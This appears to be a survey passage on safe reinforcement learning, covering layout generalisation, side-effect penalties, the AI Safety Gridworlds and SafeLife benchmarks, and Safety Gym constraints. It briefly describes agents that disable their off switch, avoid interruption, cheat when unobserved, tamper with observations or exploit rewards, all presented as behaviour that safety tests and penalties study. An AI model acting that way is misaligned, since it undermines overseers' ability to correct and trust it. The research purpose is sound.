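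In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how the number of training layouts affected a simulated wheeled robot's performance. They generated 300 courses with tightly packed static obstacles, kept 50 for testing and trained policies on 5 to 250 of the rest. To succeed, the robot had to reach the goal within a time limit without colliding.

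| Method | Training courses | Success in training | Success on unseen courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | Not reported | 43% |
| Standard | 50 | About 80% | 65% |
| Standard | 250 | About 80% | 74% |
| Lagrangian | 50 | About 80% | 74% |

With 250 training courses, a gap of about 5 percentage points remained. Most failures with the standard method at 50 courses were probably collisions, since failed runs lasted 8 seconds on average, well short of the 80-second limit. Xu and colleagues had checked that every course was solvable, but the policies also failed on about a fifth of the courses they had trained on. Even with no gap, the robot would therefore still have failed often.

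The Lagrangian method achieved the same success rate with 50 courses as the standard method did with 250. The comparison used three training runs per method. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safety constraint acts as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting details of its training data. If so, the method improves safety partly by making the policy depend less on the layout.

Tests on a physical robot showed the same pattern. Across three real settings, the policy trained on 50 courses succeeded in 2 of 9 trials, and the one trained on 250 succeeded in all 9. The difference is large, even though each policy had only nine trials.

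### Does wider training variety now close the gap?

A driving policy can avoid collisions almost as well on new scenes as on its training scenes when both come from the same source. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings using self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars. The collision rate was 0.38% on the training scenes and 0.44% on 10,000 unseen scenes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The network had only about 50,000 parameters, or five per training scene, which probably left it little room to memorise them.

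A policy can have a small gap and still not be safe enough for real roads. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds, so a 0.44% collision rate means roughly one collision per car for every half hour of driving. The same paper cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States.

The other cars in that test were also copies of the policy, so only the roads were new. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, varied the drivers as well. They tested a policy trained purely by self-play on 10,000 held-out scenes, and it collided in 1.0% of them when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% among replayed human drivers. Replayed drivers can't react and sometimes hit the policy's car from behind, but the policy was at fault in 2.1% of scenes. When the researchers also trained the policy to stay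 close to human driving, using 30 minutes of data, its at-fault rate fell to 0.7%.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that self-play policies had almost no at-fault collisions among cars driven by similar policies, but the rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce the difference. The paper recommends varying the reward during self-play so that the cars learn to drive in different ways and each policy meets a wider range of behaviour.

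Some failures have causes other than unfamiliar drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examined 56 failures of self-play policies on recorded Waymo scenes. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it. In another 14%, the car turned away from the edge so sharply that its rear hit the edge.

There is also evidence that a separate safety component can work on new layouts. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a safety layer to driving agents and tested it mainly on a motorway merge. The layer also reduced collisions on a highway, an intersection and a racetrack. The size of the reduction varied with road shape, and the paper does not claim that the layer would work everywhere.

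Another approach is to write the safety rule so that it doesn't depend on the layout. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, let a learned policy choose short-term targets for each robot, while a controller based on a model of the robot's motion adjusts the actual movements. For a robot at position pᵢ and a neighbour or obstacle at pⱼ, the controller enforces

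$$\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \;\ge\; r + d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where r is the safety radius, d₀ an extra margin, v the speed at which the two are approaching each other and a the available braking. The last term is the braking distance. Only relative positions and speeds appear in the rule, so it applies wherever the obstacles are. The researchers trained the policy with 3 robots and 3 obstacles, and safety remained nearly perfect with up to 21 robots or obstacles.

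This result did not require more varied training layouts, but it depends on the model of the robot's motion. The equations behind the controller include no random disturbance. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, or the wheels slip, the calculated braking distance is too short, whatever the layout.

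## Side-effect penalties tested in small gridworlds

Researchers running a collision test know which event they want to prevent, but other kinds of damage are harder to specify in advance. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase or scratch the furniture, and nobody can list every such side effect.

One family of methods tries to cover all side effects with a single penalty. The agent loses more reward the further the world is from the state it would have been in if the agent had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, only one such state is possible at each time step, so the comparison is well defined. Researchers developed the main penalties in small gridworlds, most of which are deterministic.

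### Two penalties and three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where r is the task reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent that has to make an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward is worth the penalty, but it walks around a vase that is only blocking a shortcut.

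Their measure, relative reachability, is based on how many states the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

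$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big).$$

If the agent pushes a box into a corner, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so it receives a larger penalty than if it had pushed the box somewhere it could be moved back from.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

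$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)},$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The absolute value means that the agent also pays for becoming more able to achieve goals, for example by disabling its own off switch.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was. The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes that incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back,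 because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the result of only the latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step. To catch delayed effects, researchers then simulate further steps of inaction from both states.

### What noise does to the comparison

In a stochastic environment, doing nothing leads to a distribution of states, so a penalty that needs a single baseline state must use a sample from that distribution.

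Suppose a vase stands by an open window, and in each episode the wind breaks it with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does. The agent can take a careful route that never touches the vase or a careless one that always breaks it. Let d be 1 if the vase is broken in the agent's episode but intact in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. The average value of d is then:

| Baseline | Careful route | Careless route |
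|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, without any wind | 0 | 1 |
| Starting state, with wind | 0.30 | 1 |
| Separate do-nothing run with its own wind | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Do-nothing run with the same wind | 0 | 0.70 |

When the baseline is a separate do-nothing run, the careful agent is penalized whenever the wind breaks its vase but not the baseline vase, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The careless agent receives no penalty in 30% of episodes, because the wind breaks the baseline vase too. Even an agent that does nothing receives an average penalty of 0.21.

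These errors can change the agent's choice. Suppose the careful route takes three extra steps, each of which loses the agent one point, and β is 5. Without wind, the agent loses 5 points on the careless route and 3 on the careful one, so it takes the careful route. With independent wind in the agent's run and the do-nothing run, it loses 3.5 points on the careless route and 3 + 5 × 0.21 = 4.05 on the careful one, so it breaks the vase. If both runs have the same wind, the losses are 3.5 and 3, and the agent takes the careful route.

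A simulator can often reproduce the same wind by reusing the evaluation seed, but a robot in a real room can't. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest comparing probabilities instead. If a vase already has a 0.3 chance of breaking, a careful route that leaves that chance unchanged would get a penalty of 0, and a careless route that raises it to 1 would get a penalty of 0.7. They knew of no method that had implemented this idea. They also warn about chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement changes everything that follows. A strong penalty there stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one may allow real damage.

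AUP is less exposed to this problem than the vase example might suggest. Its Q-values are expectations, so if the agent knows them exactly, the wind affects both sides of the comparison equally and cancels out. In practice the agent has to estimate them, and because the formula takes absolute differences, random estimation errors add to the penalty.

Krakovna's 2018 implementation relied on determinism more directly. It estimated reachability from the transitions the agent had seen, assuming each would happen the same way again, much as the Brute did with Atari games. It also used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues state that they assume determinism, and they left the stepwise baseline out of an off-switch experiment because the assumption did not hold there.

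A later method has a similar theoretical limit. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. They prove that this gives the agent no incentive to interfere with outside events, but only in deterministic environments. They also recommend running the do-nothing policy from the start of the episode, because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent leaves the front door open and the wind later knocks over a vase, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. But in a noisy environment, a longer do-nothing run gives chance events more time to make it diverge from the agent's episode.

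### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces nine environments, each on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. Several contain randomness, but the one for side effects is deterministic.

| Environment | What it tests | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Whether the agent avoids interruption | A 50% chance of interruption on one cell |
| Box pushing | Side effects | Nothing |
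| Absent supervisor | Whether the agent cheats when unobserved | The supervisor is present in half the episodes |
| Boat race | Exploiting a flawed reward | Nothing |
| Tomato watering | Tampering with its own observations | Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out per step |
| Whisky and gold | Changes to the agent itself | The agent's moves become mostly random if it drinks |
| Lava world | Changed conditions | In the test, the bridge shifts one cell up or down |
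| Friend or foe | Helpful and hostile surroundings | The room, and the position of the reward in one room |
| Island navigation | Safety during learning | Nothing |

The agent typically gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The researchers score it on a separate performance function that it never observes. In the box world, this function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms and no side-effect penalty earned high rewards there without taking into account whether they could move the box back.

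The penalties did much better in worlds of this kind. Turner's 2019 study tested agents in five, including the box world, and scored each as a pass or a fail. AUP passed all five, relative reachability passed three and an ordinary learning agent passed two. This AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, but a version that learned without a model passed four. In Krakovna's 2018 experiments, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed all three main tests (sushi, vase and box).

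Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the best score on the hidden performance function. They averaged over 20 seeds, but the layout was always the same. This shows that some β works on that layout, but a designer who can't see the hidden score would still have to find one.

Krakovna and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, and argue that more complex environments would make the good and bad behaviours harder to isolate. Leike and colleagues call their worlds "minimal safety checks" and say that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence. This is a good defence of using small worlds to compare designs. When an agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt in a world with no noise, the baseline is the likely cause, whereas in a noisy world it might take hundreds of episodes to rule out an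 accident. But a β tuned in a deterministic world may be wrong in a noisy one.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built a larger test, described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), because they worried that small hand-made environments would lead to "safety by overfitting". SafeLife uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, and disturbing them counts as a side effect. Some levels also contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so agents can train on many layouts. The benchmark uses 100 fixed levels of each type.

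To score side effects, SafeLife records 1,000 further states after an episode of length t and calculates how often each cell is alive. It does the same for a copy of the level that ran for t steps without the agent, then measures how far live cells would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a deterministic level, an agent that disturbs nothing scores exactly zero. In levels with spawners, chance alone produces a score of about 0.1 for the yellow cells.

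This method takes its 1,000 states from one long run, which works because SafeLife's random patterns keep changing and regrowing. It would not work for the vase by the window, because once the wind had broken the vase in the baseline run, the vase would be broken in all 1,000 states.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a penalty λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives results for the task of removing red cells. Performance is the share of the available points the agent earned, and lower side-effect scores are better.

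| Level type | λ | Performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.21 | – |
| No spawners | 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without spawners, a penalty of λ = 1.0 seems a reasonable compromise because it cuts side effects by about 30% and reduces performance only slightly. With spawners, the same penalty cuts performance by more than half. Even at λ = 0.5, the score for yellow side effects rises from the level expected by chance alone to 0.91. The penalty gives the agent a reason to destroy new yellow cells because they were not there at the start, and the average episode grows from 131 steps to 988. A researcher who tested only levels without spawners would have recommended a penalty that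 makes the agent more destructive in levels with spawners.

In a navigation task with oscillating and random patterns, a penalty of just 0.1 reduced the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7%, while green side effects stayed at about 0.6. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected the starting-state baseline to do badly in changing environments. Their results are therefore evidence against that baseline but do not show how relative reachability or AUP would have performed.

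### Attainable utility preservation on SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, one with spawners. To create a single auxiliary reward function, they had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for that reward and 3.9 million steps training on the task with the penalty. Most tasks used four sets of eight levels, with about five training seeds per set.

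In the three tasks without spawners, AUP's side effects were 28%, 63% and about 75% of plain PPO's. In the task with spawners, they were 39% of PPO's, and AUP earned 11% more reward. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward in that task. These results are the best evidence here that a do-nothing comparison can work despite randomness. AUP probably worked because it compares learned expectations for two actions from the same state, so it doesn't need to simulate a whole episode without the agent.

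The test still leaves some doubt about new layouts, because Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same eight levels used for training. Fixed maps caused the same weakness in collision avoidance. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of levels, up to a new one for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but AUP had fewer than PPO at every setting. That experiment used a task without spawners, so it did not combine new layouts with random events. The side-effect score also covered only green cells, so an agent that destroyed yellow patterns, as Wainwright and Eckersley's did, would not have scored worse.

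### Later work

Few later studies appear to have tested do-nothing penalties under controlled randomness. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also moved from gridworlds to SafeLife, because earlier methods had mostly been limited to worlds small enough to store a value for every state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline and bases its penalty on the difference in Q-value between acting and doing nothing.

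For language-model agents, researchers have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation rather than training against them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is an exception and applies an explicit penalty. Its agents can grant each other favours, some of which ("trap" favours) can harm a team that isn't present. The penalty reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Because the penalty targets one named harm, it avoids some of the difficulty of choosing a do-nothing baseline, but it can't cover damage that nobody listed.

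## Constrained reinforcement learning in Safety Gym

Side-effect penalties aim to cover harms that nobody listed. When researchers can name the harm, such as entering a hazard or breaking a speed limit, they can use constrained reinforcement learning, which counts how often the harm occurs and sets a limit on that count. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, two widely used sets of test environments for this method, rearrange most of their layouts for every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a map. But the robot's sensors and physics normally stay the same, and researchers often report only the average count, which can hide rare disasters.

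### A budget for the average episode

The agent receives a cost at every step as well as a reward. The cost is usually 1 if something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big],$$

where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost and d is the budget.

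*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation for agents that must stay safe while they learn. The alternative is to subtract a fixed number of points from the reward for each violation. The designer then has to guess the right number and can't check before training how safe it will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable level of violations and the algorithm looks for the penalty that achieves it.

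The expectation in J_c is over everything that varies between episodes, but during training the agent can estimate it only from the variation in its simulator.

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

PPO-Lagrangian combines the learning algorithm PPO with an adjustable price on violations. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

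where the multiplier λ is the number of reward points that one unit of cost is worth. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy πₖ for a batch of episodes and records the average cost per episode, Ĵ_c.
2. The algorithm updates the multiplier. The slope of the expression above with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a step downhill gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big),$$

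where η is the step size.

3. Neural networks estimate two "advantages" for each recorded action. A_r is the extra reward the action brings compared with what the policy usually earns from that state, and A_c is the extra cost. The algorithm combines them into A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). The division keeps the updates from growing as λ grows.
4. PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, by maximising

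$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A\big)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}.$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fraction δ in one update.

Suppose the budget is 25 and η is 0.01. If the average cost is 60, λ rises by 0.35, and violations are penalized more heavily. If the average cost then falls to 15, λ drops by 0.10, and the agent can take more risk. λ stays constant only when the average cost equals 25, or when λ is already zero and the average cost is below 25.

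The method therefore steers the agent towards the budget whenever risky behaviour earns more reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove a matching result for the optimal policy in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. If breaking the constraint would earn more reward, and the agent may pick at random between policies at the start of an episode, the optimal policy's expected cost exactly equals the budget. Such a policy has no safety margin, so any difference between the simulator and the world that raises the average cost, even slightly, will break the constraint.

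### What changes between episodes in Safety Gym

Ray and his co-authors released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, with their proposal. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged walker called Doggo, and it has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. Depending on the environment, the robot incurs a cost for entering hazards on the floor, touching fragile vases or fixed pillars, pressing the wrong button or getting in the way of moving objects called gremlins. The benchmark has 18 environments with constraints, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

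Ray and colleagues were worried that agents could succeed in earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, with little or no ability to generalise. They designed Safety Gym to prevent agents from succeeding by memorising particular trajectories. It draws a new layout from a continuous distribution at the start of every episode, and in the goal and box-pushing tasks it also moves the goal each time the robot reaches it. The robot finds objects with a simulated lidar, which gives their positions relative to the robot, so it can't rely on a memorised list of dangerous coordinates.

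The paper's randomisation applies to positions. Each environment has its own set of hazards and obstacles, and each robot's body and motors come from a fixed model file. The physics engine calculates the robot's movements from the same equations in every episode.

This design works well against memorised layouts. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, each with its own layout. A shortcut that fails on 0.1% of layouts has about a 0.005% chance of never failing in all 10,000. Safety Gym has no separate test layouts, but it hardly needs them for this purpose, because almost every layout is new to the agent. A separate set would still be useful for testing a different distribution, such as rooms with more hazards.

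A shortcut that sometimes fails during training can persist if the cost budget is large enough. An episode can cost at most 1,000, so a shortcut that fails on 0.1% of layouts adds at most 1 to the average cost. If the agent's other behaviour costs 20 per episode, the total is at most 21, which is below the budget of 25, so the multiplier does not rise.

The richer environments also changed the ranking of methods. Across the 18 environments, with three training seeds each, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget by only 2.6% as much as ordinary PPO did, but it earned just 24% of PPO's reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty from scratch at each update, earned 78% of PPO's reward but exceeded the budget by 59% as much. In the paper that introduced CPO, it had enforced constraints more reliably than Lagrangian methods. Ray and his co-authors infer that the new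 environments are harder than those previously used to test CPO, but they don't isolate the effect of random layouts from the other differences.

### Static layouts and speed limits

Researchers can also use Safety Gym's software to build environments that never change. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, compared three levels of variation:

| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | What moves between episodes |
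|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | One hazard | Only the robot's start |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | Four hazards, four vases | The robot's start and the goal |
| Dynamic | Point | Eight hazards, one vase | The robot's start, the goal and all obstacles |

CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC both learned safe policies in the static and semi-dynamic environments, although they broke the constraint early in training. Neither reached a safe level in the dynamic environment. A researcher who had tested only the first two environments would have concluded that both methods work. The comparison used ten seeds, but it can't show that the moving obstacles caused the failure, because the number of hazards also increased.

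Yang and colleagues proposed a method that stayed safe in all three environments. It first trains a "guide" to explore safely without any goal. A "student" then learns the task, and as soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes control for the rest of the episode. This result shows that the dynamic environment can be handled safely, although the guide had earlier training that the other two methods lacked.

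Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, added more robots, camera input and multi-agent tasks. It also added velocity tasks, in which a simulated body such as a humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for going too fast. These tasks have no obstacles, so there is no layout to memorise or vary.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Safety-Gymnasium* that performance fluctuated much more in the highly random navigation tasks than in the velocity tasks. In their results, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget of 25 in 15 of 40 navigation tasks but in only one of six velocity tasks. Navigation is also a harder problem, so randomness may explain only part of the difference. Still, velocity tasks alone are an easier test of a new method.

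The paper's text describes all the constrained methods as staying within budget on the velocity tasks, but its results table shows four cases above the budget of 25 across eight single-agent methods and six tasks. The largest is an average of 60 for a humanoid trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses a different policy update from PPO's.

### How an average hides rare disasters

In Safety Gym, with its budget of 25, these two agents would both pass:

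| Measure over 100 episodes | Agent A: every episode costs 20 | Agent B: 98 episodes cost 0, two cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 |
| Mean of the worst half | 20 | 40 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 20 | 400 |
| Share of episodes with any cost | 100% | 2% |

Two agents can have the same mean cost but pose different risks. Agent A often clips the edge of a hazard, while Agent B usually avoids hazards completely but spends one episode in fifty entirely inside one. If damage accumulates with each step in a hazard, as with heat, Agent B may destroy the robot while Agent A only scorches it. If any contact is unacceptable, Agent A is worse because it touches hazards in more episodes.

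A short test may miss Agent B's failures. If the agent's true failure rate is 2%, ten episodes have an 82% chance of containing no failures, which would give a measured cost of zero. With 100 episodes, the chance is still 13%.

The mean cost of the worst episodes is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Ray and his co-authors mention it as a possible constraint, along with a limit on the probability of a high-cost episode, but their own experiments limit the mean over all episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the mean of the worst half alongside the overall mean. In one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, CPO's mean cost was 43 and its worst half averaged 85, so the better half had almost no cost. In a simpler environment created for the paper, CPO met its budget of 5 with a mean cost of 4.94, but its worst half averaged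 6.35.

The worst half is still a mild test. For Agent B, it gives 40, because 48 harmless episodes dilute the two disasters. A stricter measure, such as the worst 5%, needs many more episodes, and most of these studies run few:

| Study | Training seeds | Episodes behind the final cost | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 3 | Those at the end of training | Mean |
| Ji and colleagues | At least 3 | 10 test runs | Mean |
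| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 50 per policy | Mean and standard deviation |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 100 after each round of training | Mean and standard deviation |
| Eckel and colleagues | 3 | 10, or 100 in their own environment | Mean and mean of the worst half |

PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy that samples its actions from a distribution. If researchers always use the mean of that distribution in testing, they remove another source of variation and test a slightly different policy from the one whose costs the multiplier responded to in training.

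### Counting consecutive violations

Eckel and colleagues also proposed a measure of how long violations last, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode τ in a batch D, let m be the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and l the length of the episode. Then

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

An episode spent entirely inside a hazard scores 1, while a 1,000-step episode with 20 separate one-step violations scores 0.001. The researchers calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the highest tenth of the batch values.

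In the hardest level of the paper's own environment, CPO had the same cost per training step as WCSAC, a method that trains against the worst outcomes instead of the average. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC had much longer violations. The measure also helps when an accident ends the episode. A simulated hopping robot that falls over early collects little cost, so its training can look safe, but dividing by the episode's length corrects for this.

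An unsafe agent can have a low EMCC. In three levels of the new environment, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest path through the forbidden area. Its final cost was about 9, against a budget of 5. EMCC also doesn't account for the severity of brief events, so a one-step collision at full speed counts for less than ten steps of gentle contact.

Comparisons between algorithms must also account for the number of episodes per batch. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten or more, while the methods based on SAC, including WCSAC, collected one. The maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so the measure tends to raise CPO's score relative to WCSAC's. This makes CPO's lower score more convincing.

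### Why not set the budget to zero?

Because costs are never negative, a policy can meet an average budget of zero only if every episode has zero cost. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, trained with a zero budget in Safety Gym, both still had violations after training had settled. Lowering the budget to −1 eliminated CPO's violations but also much of its reward. Negative budgets made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

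He and colleagues blame the cost signal, which stays at zero until the robot has done something unsafe. When they added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a good reward, but CPO's reward fell. They then used an evolutionary search to find an additional cost function, a neural network with 41 parameters. Agents trained with it reached zero violations in all the Safety Gym environments they tried, with rewards comparable to those of the original methods. They ran the search in only one environment, but the cost function also worked with other robots, tasks and obstacles.

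An early warning of this kind may also give the agent a margin around each hazard, which a budget on actual violations does not provide. Whether that margin is wide enough for a real robot depends on how large the errors in its sensors and world model can be.

### Small errors in the observations

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a trained policy receives slightly wrong observations. Before the policy chooses an action, an "adversary" changes each number in the observation by up to ε, without changing the robot's true position or the rules of the environment. The researchers set ε to 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones and four-legged "ants".

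Each robot had two tasks. In Run, it earned reward for moving quickly between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earned reward for following a large circle but had to stay in a narrower safe zone. The cost budget was 5. The policies came from a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, its running total and its trend.

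The researchers compared uniform random errors with errors chosen to do harm. Their maximum-cost attack uses the policy's own networks to find the error with the highest expected cost. The table gives average costs over five seeds and 50 episodes per policy. "Robust training" means the agent trained under the maximum-cost attack, which grew stronger during training.

| Task | No errors | Random errors | Maximum-cost attack | Same attack after robust training | Reward lost through robust training |
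|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 0.0 | 10% |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 3.0 | 24% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 2.2 | 12% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 0.9 | 56% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 1.9 | 35% |

Every policy met the budget when there were no errors. Random errors made policies exceed it in four of the six tasks, and the attack did so in all six. In Car-Run, where an episode lasts 200 steps, the car under attack was in violation 92% of the time.

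Random errors better represent ordinary sensor noise, which tends to cancel out from one step to the next. The attack shows how much harm errors of the same size can do if they always push in the wrong direction. The harm from a badly calibrated sensor could fall between the two, since its errors persist but aren't chosen to cause harm.

Training with random errors protects mainly against random errors. In Car-Run, it cut the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under the maximum-cost attack stayed at 184. A safety test that adds random sensor noise can therefore miss a serious weakness to systematic errors.

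A different attack, which chooses errors that maximise the robot's reward, was at least as harmful in most tasks because the most rewarding behaviour in these tasks is unsafe. In Car-Run, it raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost to 184, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement.

This second attack also shows a limit of robust training. Agents trained under the maximum-cost attack exceeded the budget in five of six tasks when they faced the reward attack, with costs of up to 13.5, though in most tasks their costs were still far below those of the original policies. In theory, a policy that stays within budget under the true maximum-cost attack is safe against every error of that size. These agents probably exceeded the budget because the attack used in training relies on learned estimates of future cost, so it doesn't always find the worst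 error.

Liu and his co-authors also derive a limit on the damage from misreading a single state s:

$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the increase in expected discounted cost. L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, p_s is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, C_m is the maximum cost per step, and γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.995 and a maximum cost of 1, the second term in the brackets is 199. If an error can shift the action probabilities by 1%, so that Lε is 0.01, one misread observation could add about 4 to the expected cost. This is a worst case, but it shows why a policy that reacts abruptly to small changes in its observations is risky. A deterministic test with perfect sensors can't detect this risk, because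 the policy never receives a slightly wrong observation.

### Changed physics and real robots

Random layouts don't protect against errors in the physics either, because the robot brakes equally well in all 10,000 of them. Suppose a car approaches hazards at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. A policy that starts braking 28 centimetres away never enters a hazard, whatever the layout. If the real floor has 20% less grip, the car needs 31 centimetres and ends up 3 centimetres inside. If it makes five such approaches per episode and takes eight steps to back out each time, the episode's cost rises from 0 to 40.

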